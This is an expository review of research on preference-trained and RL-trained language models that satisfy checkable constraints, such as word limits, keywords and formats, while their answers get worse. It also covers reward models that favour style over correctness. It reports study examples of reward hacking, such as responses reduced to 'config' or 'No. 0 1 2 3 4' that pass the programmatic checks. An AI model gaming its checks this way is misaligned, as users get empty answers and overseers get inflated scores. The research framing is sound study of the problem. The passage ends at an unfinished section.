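# Overfitting to surface instructions at the expense of semantic judgement in preference-trained models

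## What does it mean to follow an instruction's surface and lose the judgement of quality?

A language model trained on human preferences or automatic rewards overfits to surface instructions when it gets better at the parts of an instruction that are easy to check, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a list format, but worse at producing or recognising a good answer. This fault occurs both in models that write answers and in models that score them. Developers use scoring models to train writing models, so a writing model can pick up the fault from the model that scores it.

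*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model (DeepSeek, 2026). The model answered a user's question with an explanation that three judge models rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the same question also required the response to contain exactly five numbers, the model returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4". A program counted five numbers and passed the response, but the judges rated it 2.00.

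The condition did not force so poor an answer, since an explanation can easily contain five numbers. The prompt comes from IFBench, a benchmark of 300 prompts with machine-checkable conditions. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built it in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* and checked the prompts by hand to exclude cases where a model could not satisfy both the question and the condition. The example does not show that training caused the failure, because it only compares one finished model's answers to two prompts.

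### Request, constraint and the two scores

Such a prompt has two parts, a request and a constraint. The request is the task ("explain this", "write a recipe for tiramisu"). A constraint is a condition on the output, such as a maximum length or a word that must appear. Constraint satisfaction is the share of responses that pass the programmatic checks. Yoon and colleagues use the more lenient of IFBench's two scoring rules, under which the program also checks the response without its first or last line and without some formatting marks, so that a stray introductory sentence does not make the response fail.

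Response quality is how well a response answers the request, as rated by people or judge models. In the DeepSeek example, each judge model saw the request without the constraint and gave a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. A judge model used this way may mark a response down for something odd that the user asked for, such as an emoji after every sentence. Some constraints also make a good answer harder to write, such as Pyatkin and colleagues' example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may occur twice. Somewhat lower ratings are therefore expected under a constraint, but a fall from 9.33 to 2.00 for the sake of five numbers is far larger than expected.

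A constraint is one kind of structured instruction feature, which is any explicit, separately checkable property that an instruction or rubric specifies. A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge model uses to score a response. Semantic judgement is the ability to tell which answer serves the request better in substance, whatever its form. Exercising this judgement is a scoring model's entire task, but in a writing model it can be observed only indirectly, through the quality of what the model writes.

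### How preferences become a training signal

A language model first learns from a very large body of text (pretraining), then learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). For SFT, someone has to write good answers. Comparing two answers is usually easier than writing one, so preference training uses comparisons.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies Lambert's textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and says that air molecules scatter short wavelengths more than long ones. The other says that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator marks the better response as chosen and the other as rejected.

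To turn such marks into scores, most developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). If one writes each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, the expression becomes

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

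The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 2 gives about 88 per cent, and adding 100 to both scores changes nothing.

A reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a score r for a prompt and response. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. The gradient of this loss determines how strongly each pair changes the model. Lambert notes that developers usually go through the pairs only once, because further passes would overfit the reward model to them.

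A preference label doesn't record why a response was preferred. An annotator may have chosen it for its accuracy, tone or length, and the loss is the same in every case. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert says that a reward model squeezes helpfulness, honesty, format, length and taste into a single number. Sometimes the developer builds a pair so that the reason is known. Lambert describes pairs for the prompt "Describe the ocean. Respond in all lowercase." The chosen response comes from the full prompt, the rejected one comes from the prompt without the constraint, and a few lines of code confirm the label. In his illustration, the two responses make the same points in nearly the same words, so a model trained on this pair learns about capitalization but nothing about the ocean. He adds that in such narrow domains, these automatic pairs can work better than pairs that someone judged for quality.

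There are two common ways to train the policy, the model that writes the responses, on preferences. With a reward model, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference),

where x is the prompt, y the response, and the KL term measures how far the policy has moved from a frozen copy of its starting point. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces r with β times the log of a ratio, the probability of the response under the policy divided by its probability under the frozen copy. The policy then trains on the pairs directly.

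### Replacing the judge with a program

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) drops preferences altogether. The reward comes from a program that tests whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code runs. Applied to constraints, the method is IF-RLVR. Yoon and colleagues write its reward for a response y and constraints c_1 to c_n as

r(c, y) = (1/n) · Σ v_i(c_i, y),

where v_i is 1 if the response meets constraint i and 0 otherwise. The request does not occur in this formula. "No. 0 1 2 3 4" earns full reward for "exactly five numbers" whatever the user wanted to know.

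The order of these stages has changed. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) gives the recipe of 2022 and 2023 as SFT, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning against it. From 2024, open projects such as Tülu 3 and later Olmo 3, both from the Allen Institute for AI, settled on SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. In 2026, several developers moved to training specialists and merging them. For DeepSeek V4, for example, DeepSeek trained separate experts with SFT and reinforcement learning, then had a single model learn from all of them.

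In the SFT–DPO–RLVR order, IF-RLVR starts from a model that has already gone through preference training. If answers get worse during IF-RLVR, the first thing to suspect is the program's check rather than the earlier preference pairs. Much of the strongest evidence for the trade-off comes from this later stage, so it does not automatically apply to preference training. The two kinds of training are not fully distinct, however, because a program can also label preference pairs. Pyatkin and colleagues used DPO, a preference-training method, to train models on pairs whose preferences came from a program. The pairs covered 31,751 prompts, and in each pair the chosen response met every constraint while the rejected one broke at least one.

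### Overfitting, over-optimisation and shortcut learning

In ordinary overfitting, a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new examples of the same task. Lambert stresses in *Over Optimization* that training and test accuracy measure the same thing on different data. Pyatkin and colleagues report a case close to this. IFEval, an older benchmark, uses 25 constraint templates, from which developers have long generated training data. The 8-billion-parameter DPO version of Tülu 3 met about 81 per cent of IFEval's constraints but only about 25 per cent of those in IFBench, whose 58 templates were new. Pyatkin and colleagues interpret gaps like this as overfitting, but part of the gap must have another cause, since they also chose the IFBench constraints to be difficult.

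Over-optimisation is a different failure, in which a proxy (a measurable stand-in for the goal) keeps improving while performance on the goal itself gets worse. The model may still do very well on new examples when judged by the proxy. Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that isolates this effect in preference training. Consulting human raters throughout training would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the "gold" standard and labelled the comparisons. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels, and reinforcement learning then trained policies to score highly on the smaller models only. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. The fall came later and was gentler when the proxy model was larger.

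IF-RLVR can produce the same failure without any learned reward model. Pyatkin and colleagues show a response from one over-optimised policy to a school algebra problem, which asked how much a flower shop should cut the price of a pot to make the most profit (the answer is 19.6 yuan). The prompt also required at least 972 words, several unrelated keywords (including "shoulder" and "physical") and six highlighted passages. The policy repeated the keywords in bold and never attempted the problem. Richer checks do not remove the difficulty in principle. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) combines format scripts with a judge model's verdicts on style and coherence, but still treats the combination as a proxy that stops tracking the real task under strong optimisation.

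In shortcut learning, a model learns a cue from its data in place of the goal. Suppose that in most preference pairs the better answer is also the longer one. A reward model can then get most pairs right by measuring length. An ordinary held-out test does not expose this, because the same shortcut works on new pairs from the same source. Only conflict pairs, in which the better answer does worse on the surface feature, can reveal it. An example is a short correct answer paired with a long empty one. Length is a plausible shortcut in practice. Lambert reports that average users of public comparison sites tend to prefer longer answers, which they find more thorough, and he calls length the easiest surface feature to over-optimise.

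One of these failures can lead to another. A reward model that has learned a shortcut is a flawed proxy, so reinforcement learning against it will produce over-optimisation. A reward model can also overfit its own training pairs, with the same result. But the failures need different remedies. Training on more varied constraints is a sensible remedy for overfitting, and in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments it helped models follow unfamiliar constraints. Yet the IF-RLVR policy's answers were rated lower than those of the model it started from. More varied constraints don't fix a reward that leaves out the request. The fault is therefore mostly over-optimisation and shortcut learning, even though it is called "overfitting".

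### What would prove the claim

The claim requires measuring two things separately on the same model, before and after a stage of training. For a policy, constraint satisfaction should rise while response quality falls. For a reward model, the measure that rises could be its accuracy at identifying which response obeys the constraint, and the measure that falls could be its accuracy on conflict pairs.

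Comparisons between different models are weaker evidence. Yoon and colleagues find that frontier models that satisfy more constraints tend to give lower-quality responses, but those models also differ in size, data and training recipe. The prompts, including their constraints, also have to stay the same. Otherwise, the unavoidable drop in quality from an awkward constraint would look like damage from training.

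A single overall score is not enough to judge a model, even when the score is good. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users absurdly, and withdrew it within days. Lambert recounts that benchmarks looked good and users in trials preferred the new version. Expert testers felt that something was off, but no evaluation measured flattery.

The quality measure must also stay out of the training signal, or it becomes another proxy. Yoon and colleagues saw this on a small scale. When they rewarded policies with the same judge prompt they later used for evaluation, quality ratings were generally higher than under their own method, as one would expect from rewarding the metric directly. A held-out semantic check is a test of semantic judgement that is never used in training.

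Preference training can raise instruction-following and quality scores together. In the results that Pyatkin and colleagues list for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, DPO, a form of preference training, raised IFEval from 72.8 to 81.1 and AlpacaEval 2, on which a judge model compares whole answers, from 12.4 to 33.5. The AlpacaEval gain may overstate the improvement, because judge models can favour length and style, and Lambert warns that gains on such benchmarks do not carry over in proportion to real use. Still, these results do not show instruction following improving at the expense of quality. Yoon and colleagues did find that trade-off at the IF-RLVR stage in all five model settings they trained, with quality ratings falling by an average of about 1.5 points out of ten.

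## Does training on checkable constraints make answers worse?

Training on checkable constraints usually makes answers worse at the IF-RLVR stage. In the main before-and-after comparisons by Pyatkin and colleagues and by Yoon and colleagues, the policy trained with IF-RLVR met more constraints, but judge models gave its answers lower scores. Quality did not fall in one of Yoon and colleagues' additional runs, but a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model left constraint satisfaction almost unchanged in that run. The size of the quality loss varies with the model and the type of constraint. There is much less evidence on preference training. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on constraints with DPO but published only its constraint scores.

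### One model before and after training

Pyatkin and colleagues took the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after its DPO stage, trained it further with IF-RLVR, and tested it on both IFEval and IFBench. IFEval covers familiar constraints on length, keywords, capitalisation and format. IFBench has stranger ones, such as writing two statements for every question or using only words whose lengths are prime numbers. Some of the IFBench constraints came from people who had tried them on language models, and the researchers wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They attached most of these constraints to unpublished requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to keep the test out of models' training data.

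The training prompts combined requests from Tülu 3's SFT data with constraints from IFEval and from IFTrain, a set of 29 new templates that do not occur in IFBench. Most experiments used between 60,000 and 100,000 prompts. A prompt could include several constraints, and a list of known conflicts was used to avoid combining contradictory ones.

The training algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a program scored each one. GRPO then made the responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

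| Test | What it measures | Before IF-RLVR | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | familiar constraints | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | unfamiliar constraints | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | whole answers, compared by a judge model | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | multiple-choice exam questions | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BBH | reasoning puzzles | 68.7 | 68.9 |

The training lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12.2 points, more than half of what DPO had added. Pyatkin and colleagues say that the training "slightly harms" some evaluations, which is a mild description of this drop. The scores for mathematics, knowledge and reasoning hardly moved. Questions on those tests mostly have one short correct answer, so a model can keep its score on them while writing less substantial answers to open questions.

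Reinforcement learning with programmatic checks does not always have this effect. The released Tülu 3 went through a different RLVR stage after the same DPO stage, and it scored 34.5 on AlpacaEval 2, slightly above the DPO version. It also gained far less on constraints, reaching 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues also list a Qwen 2.5 model that scored 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2 after IF-RLVR, but that model had no earlier instruction training and no score from before IF-RLVR, so the figure cannot show whether IF-RLVR made its answers worse.

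In a second test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated responses to the constraint prompts by how well they answered the prompt with the constraint removed. On both IFEval and IFBench, it rated the starting policy's responses higher, although the trained policy passed more of the programmatic checks. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that the starting policy is better at following the general instruction and the trained policy is better at following the constraint. When asked for the tiramisu recipe in which no word may occur twice, many models write the recipe but break the rule, while models trained with IF-RLVR tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe.

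### Frontier models and released checkpoints

Yoon and colleagues looked for the same pattern in existing frontier models from other developers. Each model answered IFBench requests twice, once without the constraint and once with it. Three judge models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the responses, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

Every model in this comparison earned high ratings when given the request without the constraint. Adding the constraint lowered every model's ratings, most of all for the models with the highest constraint satisfaction. The most compliant models were therefore not simply bad at the questions, but the comparison can't identify the cause because the models differ in almost every respect. Yoon and colleagues note that high satisfaction and low quality tend to occur together in models whose developers used reinforcement learning for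 instruction following, citing DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

The relation between constraint accuracy and the judge's ratings varies by model. In an earlier comparison of four models, Pyatkin and colleagues found that the two scores tracked each other most closely in the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 and that their relation was most negative in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

Users who consult published rankings may not notice the problem. Artificial Analysis, a widely used site for comparing models, measures instruction following only by IFBench's constraint score, according to Yoon and colleagues.

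The Allen Institute for AI has released OLMo 3 checkpoints from successive stages of training, which allows a closer comparison. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of checkpoints, each with one taken after DPO and one taken after the later RLVR stage. In all three pairs, the RLVR checkpoint satisfied more constraints but received lower quality ratings.

They also used a measure that needs no judge model. They computed each response's average log-likelihood per token (a word or part of a word) under the DPO checkpoint, with only the request as input. A response that has little to do with the request gets a low value. The RLVR checkpoints' responses scored lower here too. Part of that drop is harmless, since a response that obeys an odd constraint is bound to be less likely when the input leaves that constraint out.

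The models in each pair share a family and most of their training history, so they are better evidence than the frontier models. But OLMo 3's reinforcement learning covered other tasks as well as constraints, and any of them could have contributed to the fall in quality.

### Five matched training runs

Yoon and colleagues trained models themselves to isolate the effect of the constraint reward. They used 95,373 prompts released by Pyatkin and colleagues, each with one to five constraints. They started from Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without its thinking mode (in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering), and the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B. The only reward was the programmatic check, apart from a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to rate the answers and averaged three evaluation runs for each model.

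Across the five settings, average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93 per cent. Response quality fell in every setting, and its average dropped from 4.51 to 2.96 out of ten. For Qwen3-1.7B with thinking disabled, constraint satisfaction rose from 22.22 to 41.44 per cent, while quality fell from 3.98 to 2.16 and the average response shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

Quality fell even on prompts where the model had met the constraint before training. Yoon and colleagues grouped the prompts by whether the response passed the program's check before and after training. Quality fell by 2.05 points on average where a failed check became a pass, and by 1.26 points where the response had already passed. In the second group, the starting model had met the same constraints with better answers on average, so the constraints cannot explain the loss there.

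One prompt from the second group asked for an explanation of a Python function and allowed no word to appear more than five times. The starting model explained the function in three sentences, passed the check and received 7 out of 10 from the judge. After IF-RLVR, the model's entire response was the word "config", which also passed the check but received 1 out of 10.

One newly passed check came from a request to define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The starting model defined all four but left out the marks, so it failed the check, though its answer scored 5 for quality. The trained model passed by putting the marks in front of the four terms, but it left out the definitions and scored 1 for quality.

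Yoon and colleagues also tested the same models on ComplexBench, which shows the division more directly because it scores several aspects of a response separately. Its utility score covers usefulness and factual accuracy, while its format score covers output format and length, the aspects closest to the training constraints.

| Starting model | Utility before | Utility after | Format before | Format after |
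|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.1 | 40.9 | 50.7 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 54.9 | 50.9 | 51.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.3 | 52.6 | 55.6 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 63.3 | 62.6 | 57.7 | 63.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 58.9 | 50.0 | 51.4 | 55.4 |

Utility and the score for semantic requirements (conditions on what a response says) fell in all five settings, while the format score rose in four. Across ComplexBench and two similar benchmarks, IF-RLVR improved on the starting model in only 14 of 45 comparisons.

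The damage varied, and Qwen3-4B in thinking mode lost less than a point of utility. On AdvancedIF, a benchmark with expert-written criteria, the share of its responses that met every criterion rose from 41.1 to 44.6 per cent. Thinking before answering may offer some protection, but these runs don't isolate its effect because the thinking models also trained with a higher learning rate and a longer response limit. Qwen3-4B in thinking mode also went through the data three times instead of four.

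### Which constraints gain and what they cost

In Pyatkin and colleagues' results for Tülu 3, the pass rate rose most on constraints on individual words. A typical word constraint requires each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. The pass rate on IFBench's word constraints rose from 7.0 to 48.1 per cent, compared with 13.3 to 36.7 per cent for sentence constraints, 35.2 to 64.3 per cent for format constraints and 45.3 to 53.1 per cent for counting constraints.

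Yoon and colleagues found that the starting models struggled more with word constraints than with any other type. IF-RLVR then produced the largest rise in constraint satisfaction on these prompts, but also the largest fall in quality. Responses to them became much shorter, and a shorter response has fewer chances to break a rule about words, such as a rule against repeating them. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the policy meets the constraint by leaving out content that the answer needed.

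Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SciIF*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on example solutions to science problems and then applied reinforcement learning. Seventy per cent of the reward depended on written evidence that the solution respected scientific constraints, such as giving units or checking boundary conditions, and 30 per cent depended on a correct answer. The reward contained no IFEval checks, yet the number of IFEval prompts the model passed rose from 435 to 450 out of 541.

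Su and colleagues examined the 48 prompts that the trained model passed and the original failed. The reverse happened on 33 prompts, which left a net gain of 15. Most of the improvements concerned length limits, upper and lower case, forbidden words, letter counts and banned punctuation. One prompt asked for a nappy advertisement written entirely in JSON, a data format. The original model failed because it added an introductory sentence, while the trained model returned only the JSON. Another prompt asked for a blog post of under 300 words about a trip to Japan, and the trained model stayed within the limit while the original ran well over it.

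In both cases the shorter response served the user better. Su and colleagues did not rate the quality of the IFEval answers, so their study cannot show whether other responses lost something useful. On their science problems, the share of correct answers rose from 24.3 to 31.7 per cent in the main results, although an appendix gives the later figure as 25.7. Unlike the IF-RLVR reward, theirs gave direct credit for correct answers.

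In *SciIF*, Su and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on IFEval-style data, and its average score on three MMLU science subjects dropped from 63.3 to 47.0 per cent. Fine-tuning on their own science data raised it to 67.0. This was SFT, so the results are not evidence about preference training or IF-RLVR. But the 16.3-point drop is much larger than the 2.3 points that Tülu 3 lost on the full MMLU test under IF-RLVR.

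*MDP-GRPO* (2026), which proposes a more stable version of GRPO for prompts with several constraints, reports that gains were similarly concentrated. Scores for constraints on format, punctuation and length came close to the maximum, whereas scores for constraints that depend mainly on knowledge, such as those on language, improved little. The paper attributes this to programmatic rewards correcting failures to comply while adding little new knowledge. This fits the flat knowledge scores of Tülu 3, but it does not explain why answers get worse, since the model that answered "config" had previously been able to explain the function.

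### Preference training on a single feature

Pyatkin and colleagues' DPO experiment comes closest to testing preference training on constraints. They started with the DPO version of Tülu 3, which scored 81.1 on IFEval and 25.5 on IFBench, and trained it further on pairs in which only the chosen response met every constraint. This had little effect on constraint satisfaction, with scores of 79.7 and 29.3. GRPO with the same prompts and starting model reached 89.7 and 30.6. Without quality ratings, we can't tell whether the DPO training made the answers worse.

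Evidence from preference training itself comes from image generation. In *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) used DPO to tune Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model. They generated 16 images for each of 100,000 prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a preference pair. When the reward model scored only beauty and ignored the prompt, the tuned model beat the original on beauty in 81.8 per cent of comparisons, but on fidelity to the prompt in only 46.4 per cent, where 50 would mean no change. A model tuned only on fidelity still beat the original on beauty in 55.9 per cent of comparisons, although a model tuned on several scores at once did so in 78.6 per cent. The beauty-only result is the closer parallel to IF-RLVR, because both rewards ignore what the user asked for.

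### Could something else explain the fall?

Some constraints rule out a good answer. Pyatkin and colleagues checked their prompts for such conflicts, yet two of IFBench's 58 templates require the model not to answer the request. One requires it to repeat the request with the first word changed, and the other requires it to output a given sentence and ignore everything else. A model that follows either constraint will get a poor quality rating, because the judge is shown the request without the constraint. As training makes a model better at following constraints, prompts like these lower its average rating even if its other answers are no worse.

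This may explain part of the 2.05-point fall on newly passed prompts. The 1.26-point fall on prompts the model had already passed is much harder to explain this way, because the model met the constraints both times.

Judge models may also favour long answers. Yoon and colleagues' judge prompt rewards depth and "sufficient detail", so short answers lose points by design, and IF-RLVR makes responses shorter. But length alone does not earn a high rating. One experimental reward raised Qwen3-1.7B's average response to 1,677 tokens, but its quality score was 1.91, below the 2.16 it got after ordinary IF-RLVR. Those long responses were highly repetitive, so this result doesn't show that the judge treats a concise answer and a longer good one equally. The three-sentence explanation of the Python function is better evidence that a short answer can score well, since it received a 7 with only 42 words.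 Both research groups took their quality scores from judge models. Ratings by people, or a comparison of answers of similar length, would show how much of the fall in quality scores comes from brevity alone.

A third possibility is that any further training would have lowered quality. As a control, Yoon and colleagues trained the same five models on the same prompts with a reward that also takes account of the request. Average quality ended at 4.59, slightly above where it began, and constraint satisfaction rose less than under IF-RLVR, to 34.64 per cent. The two sets of runs differed only in the reward, so the reward must have caused the fall in quality under IF-RLVR, not the extra training or the data.

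The controlled evidence therefore consists of Yoon and colleagues' five pairs of runs and Pyatkin and colleagues' before-and-after comparison of Tülu 3, which, unlike the paired runs, did not control for the effect of further training. The two studies are not fully independent, because they share an author, Hamish Ivison, and Yoon and colleagues used the earlier study's benchmark, training prompts and judge prompt. Their results on ComplexBench, which other researchers built, make it less likely that the trade-off is specific to IFBench. All the controlled runs used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. For frontier models, the only evidence is the comparison between finished systems, which cannot show how much of the drop IF-RLVR caused.

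## Do reward models and AI judges show the same fault?

Many reward models and AI judges show a related fault, favouring longer and more heavily formatted answers even when the content is wrong. There is only indirect evidence that learning explicit criteria makes them lose semantic judgement. In the two experiments closest to a direct test, judges trained on stated criteria roughly kept or improved their accuracy on general tests. In other tests, some reward models gave too little weight to explicit criteria, the opposite of IF-RLVR's effect on policies.

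### The closest thing to a direct test

A direct test would train a judge on preference pairs that differ only in structured instruction features, then separately measure its accuracy on those features and on overall quality. No one appears to have trained such a judge, but suitable test sets exist. *J1* (2025) evaluated a trained judge on 205 pairs about constraints, such as a summary of under 15 words, and on about 10,200 pairs in which people had chosen between chatbot answers.

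Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) came closest to answering this question in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. They observe that many preferences depend on something the prompt leaves out. A doctor and a patient, for example, may need different answers to the same medical question. Context-aware preference modelling therefore splits the judge's task into two steps, first establishing the context, such as a criterion or a description of the user, and then comparing the responses in that context.

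Let Δ be the true difference in value between two responses and Δ̂ the judge's estimate of it. If c is the true context and ĉ the context that the judge assumes, then

|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

The term |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| on the right is the error the judge would make even if it were given the context. The other term is how much its estimate changes when it is based on the wrong context. Training on explicit criteria can reduce the first term, but it won't necessarily help when users don't state what they want.

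For their training data, Pitis and colleagues built pairs of responses in which the preference reverses when the criterion changes. In one example, the prompt is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers economics. The first is better if the criterion is verified nutritional facts, and the second is better if the criterion is discussion of the food industry. Without a criterion, neither is better, so a judge can only guess. GPT-4 Turbo generated the data, and people agreed with at least 95 per cent of the labels in a small check.

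The researchers then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model on about 34,000 samples. These included the reversible pairs and pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The table gives the share of preferences the model predicted correctly.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible pairs, with a stated criterion | 86.7 | 98.5 |
| Reversible pairs, with a stated scenario | 74.9 | 96.2 |
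| HHH (helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness), no context | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| RewardBench (chat, safety, reasoning), no context | 81.8 | 83.8 |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by users), no context | 77.6 | 77.2 |

After this preference training, the model was much better at applying explicit criteria and showed no clear loss elsewhere. But the UltraFeedback pairs may have protected its general judgement. Many of the criteria also require reading for meaning, so they offer less of a shortcut than a word count does. An average over a general test set could also hide a loss on conflict pairs.

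Studies of audio judges don't settle the question either. In *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a music reward model that gives one score for musicality and another for how well the music matches the prompt. Their human annotators also judged the two separately. But the model learned both scores together, so the experiment can't show whether learning one harms the other. In *JASTIN* (2026), a speech and audio judge performed best on validation data at about step 6,000 of 11,000, then got worse while its training loss kept falling. The paper attributes this to the model losing some of its original language abilities. Without separate scores for features and quality, ordinary overfitting would explain the decline equally well. For images, Lee and colleagues' beauty-only experiment tested the image generator, not the judge.

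### How RM-Bench separates style from correctness

RM-Bench (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a judge still prefers the correct answer when the style changes. Each prompt comes with a correct answer and a flawed one, each written in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing every correct version with every flawed version gives nine comparisons per prompt.

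| | Flawed, short | Flawed, long | Flawed, long and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | normal | hard | hard |
| Correct, long | easy | normal | hard |
| Correct, long and formatted | easy | easy | normal |

In an easy comparison, the correct answer has the more elaborate style. In a normal comparison, the styles match. In a hard comparison, the flawed answer is longer or more formatted, which makes it a conflict pair. A judge's overall score is the average of its easy, normal and hard accuracy.

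A judge that looked only at style would score 100 per cent on easy comparisons, about 50 on normal ones and 0 on hard ones, while a judge that ignored style would do equally well on all three. The gap between easy and hard accuracy therefore measures how strongly style affects the judge's choices. Normal accuracy measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones when style gives no clue.

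In the table below, the rows for Qwen3-8B as a reward model come from *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026), and the others come from *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B as a reward model, standard design | 93.1 | 73.9 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B as a reward model, AdaJudge design | 93.5 | 76.8 | 43.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a reward model | 89.3 | 75.8 | 52.6 |
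| GPT-4.1, prompted | 85.7 | 77.0 | 69.5 |
| RM-R1 32B (DeepSeek-distilled), reasons before judging | 89.5 | 85.4 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 76.4 | 74.3 | 74.4 |
| RewardAnything-8B, reasons before judging | 89.4 | 85.3 | 84.4 |

The Skywork model's accuracy falls by almost 37 points between easy and hard comparisons. Its normal accuracy of 75.8 per cent shows that it can often identify the correct answer, so on many hard pairs style outweighs a judgement it can make. The gaps are much smaller for the judges that write out their reasoning, but those models also differ from the reward models in size and training.

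A reward model's overall score can rise even as the model becomes more dependent on style. Miao and colleagues trained reward models from Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, on about 40,500 human-labelled preference pairs. They replaced the standard method of condensing a response into a single score with their own. Easy accuracy rose from 79.1 to 92.2 per cent and normal accuracy from 60.2 to 66.0, but hard accuracy fell from 34.7 to 21.1. The overall score still rose from 58.0 to 59.8, although the new model prefers the flawed answer in almost four out of five hard comparisons. The same method raised hard accuracy with Qwen3-8B, so it does not always have this effect.

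Qwen3-8B appears in both papers, which allows a rough comparison between a prompted model and one trained on preferences. Normal accuracy is almost the same, at 74.3 and 73.9 per cent. Hard accuracy is 74.4 per cent for the prompted model but only 34.8 for the standard reward model. One would expect this pattern if preference training had taught the model a shortcut. But Yu and colleagues instructed the prompted model to put factual correctness above style and length, and it could reason before answering, while the reward model only produced a score. Either the instructions or the reasoning could account for much of the gap.

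RM-Bench also differs from the instruction-following tests because its prompts do not ask for the longer or more formatted style. A gap on RM-Bench therefore shows that a judge overvalues features nobody requested, but not how the judge would weigh a broken word limit against a better explanation.

### Judges trained on stated principles

Yu and colleagues trained a judge to apply principles written in ordinary language, such as a preference for clear wording without jargon. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and kept 50 for testing. Four language models scored responses against each principle, and an algorithm combined their verdicts into a ranking. Two people also had to accept each ranking in the test set, RABench.

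Their judge, RewardAnything, started from Qwen3-8B and was trained with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Pyatkin and colleagues used for IF-RLVR. But the reward was very different, depending mainly on whether the judge's scores and ranking agreed with the combined verdict and less on whether its output was well formed.

Training raised this judge's accuracy on RABench from 71.3 to 81.9 per cent. Its overall RM-Bench score rose from 75.0 to 86.4 and its hard accuracy from 74.4 to 84.4, so learning to follow principles did not make it worse at choosing a correct answer over a more elaborate wrong one. This is good evidence against an unavoidable trade-off between the two skills, but weaker evidence of what the judge does by default. Its principle on RM-Bench was to value correctness over presentation, so the test again measured how well it followed an explicit instruction.

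When Yu and colleagues used the same data for supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO, accuracy on RABench fell to 62.3 per cent, nine points below the untrained Qwen3-8B. They suggest that the fine-tuned model memorised its examples. Accuracy fell on the principles themselves, so this looks like ordinary overfitting rather than a gain on explicit features at the expense of quality.

A judge can also use the instruction to check whether a response addresses the request. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes a method in which a model reads a response, guesses the instruction behind it, and scores the response higher the more closely the guess matches the real instruction. If a user asks for the symbolic animal of the United States and the response names pandas, the model may guess that the question was about China, which lowers the score. According to the paper, the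 method therefore catches some factual errors, but a recoverable instruction is only a proxy for quality.

### Why narrow criteria are easier to learn

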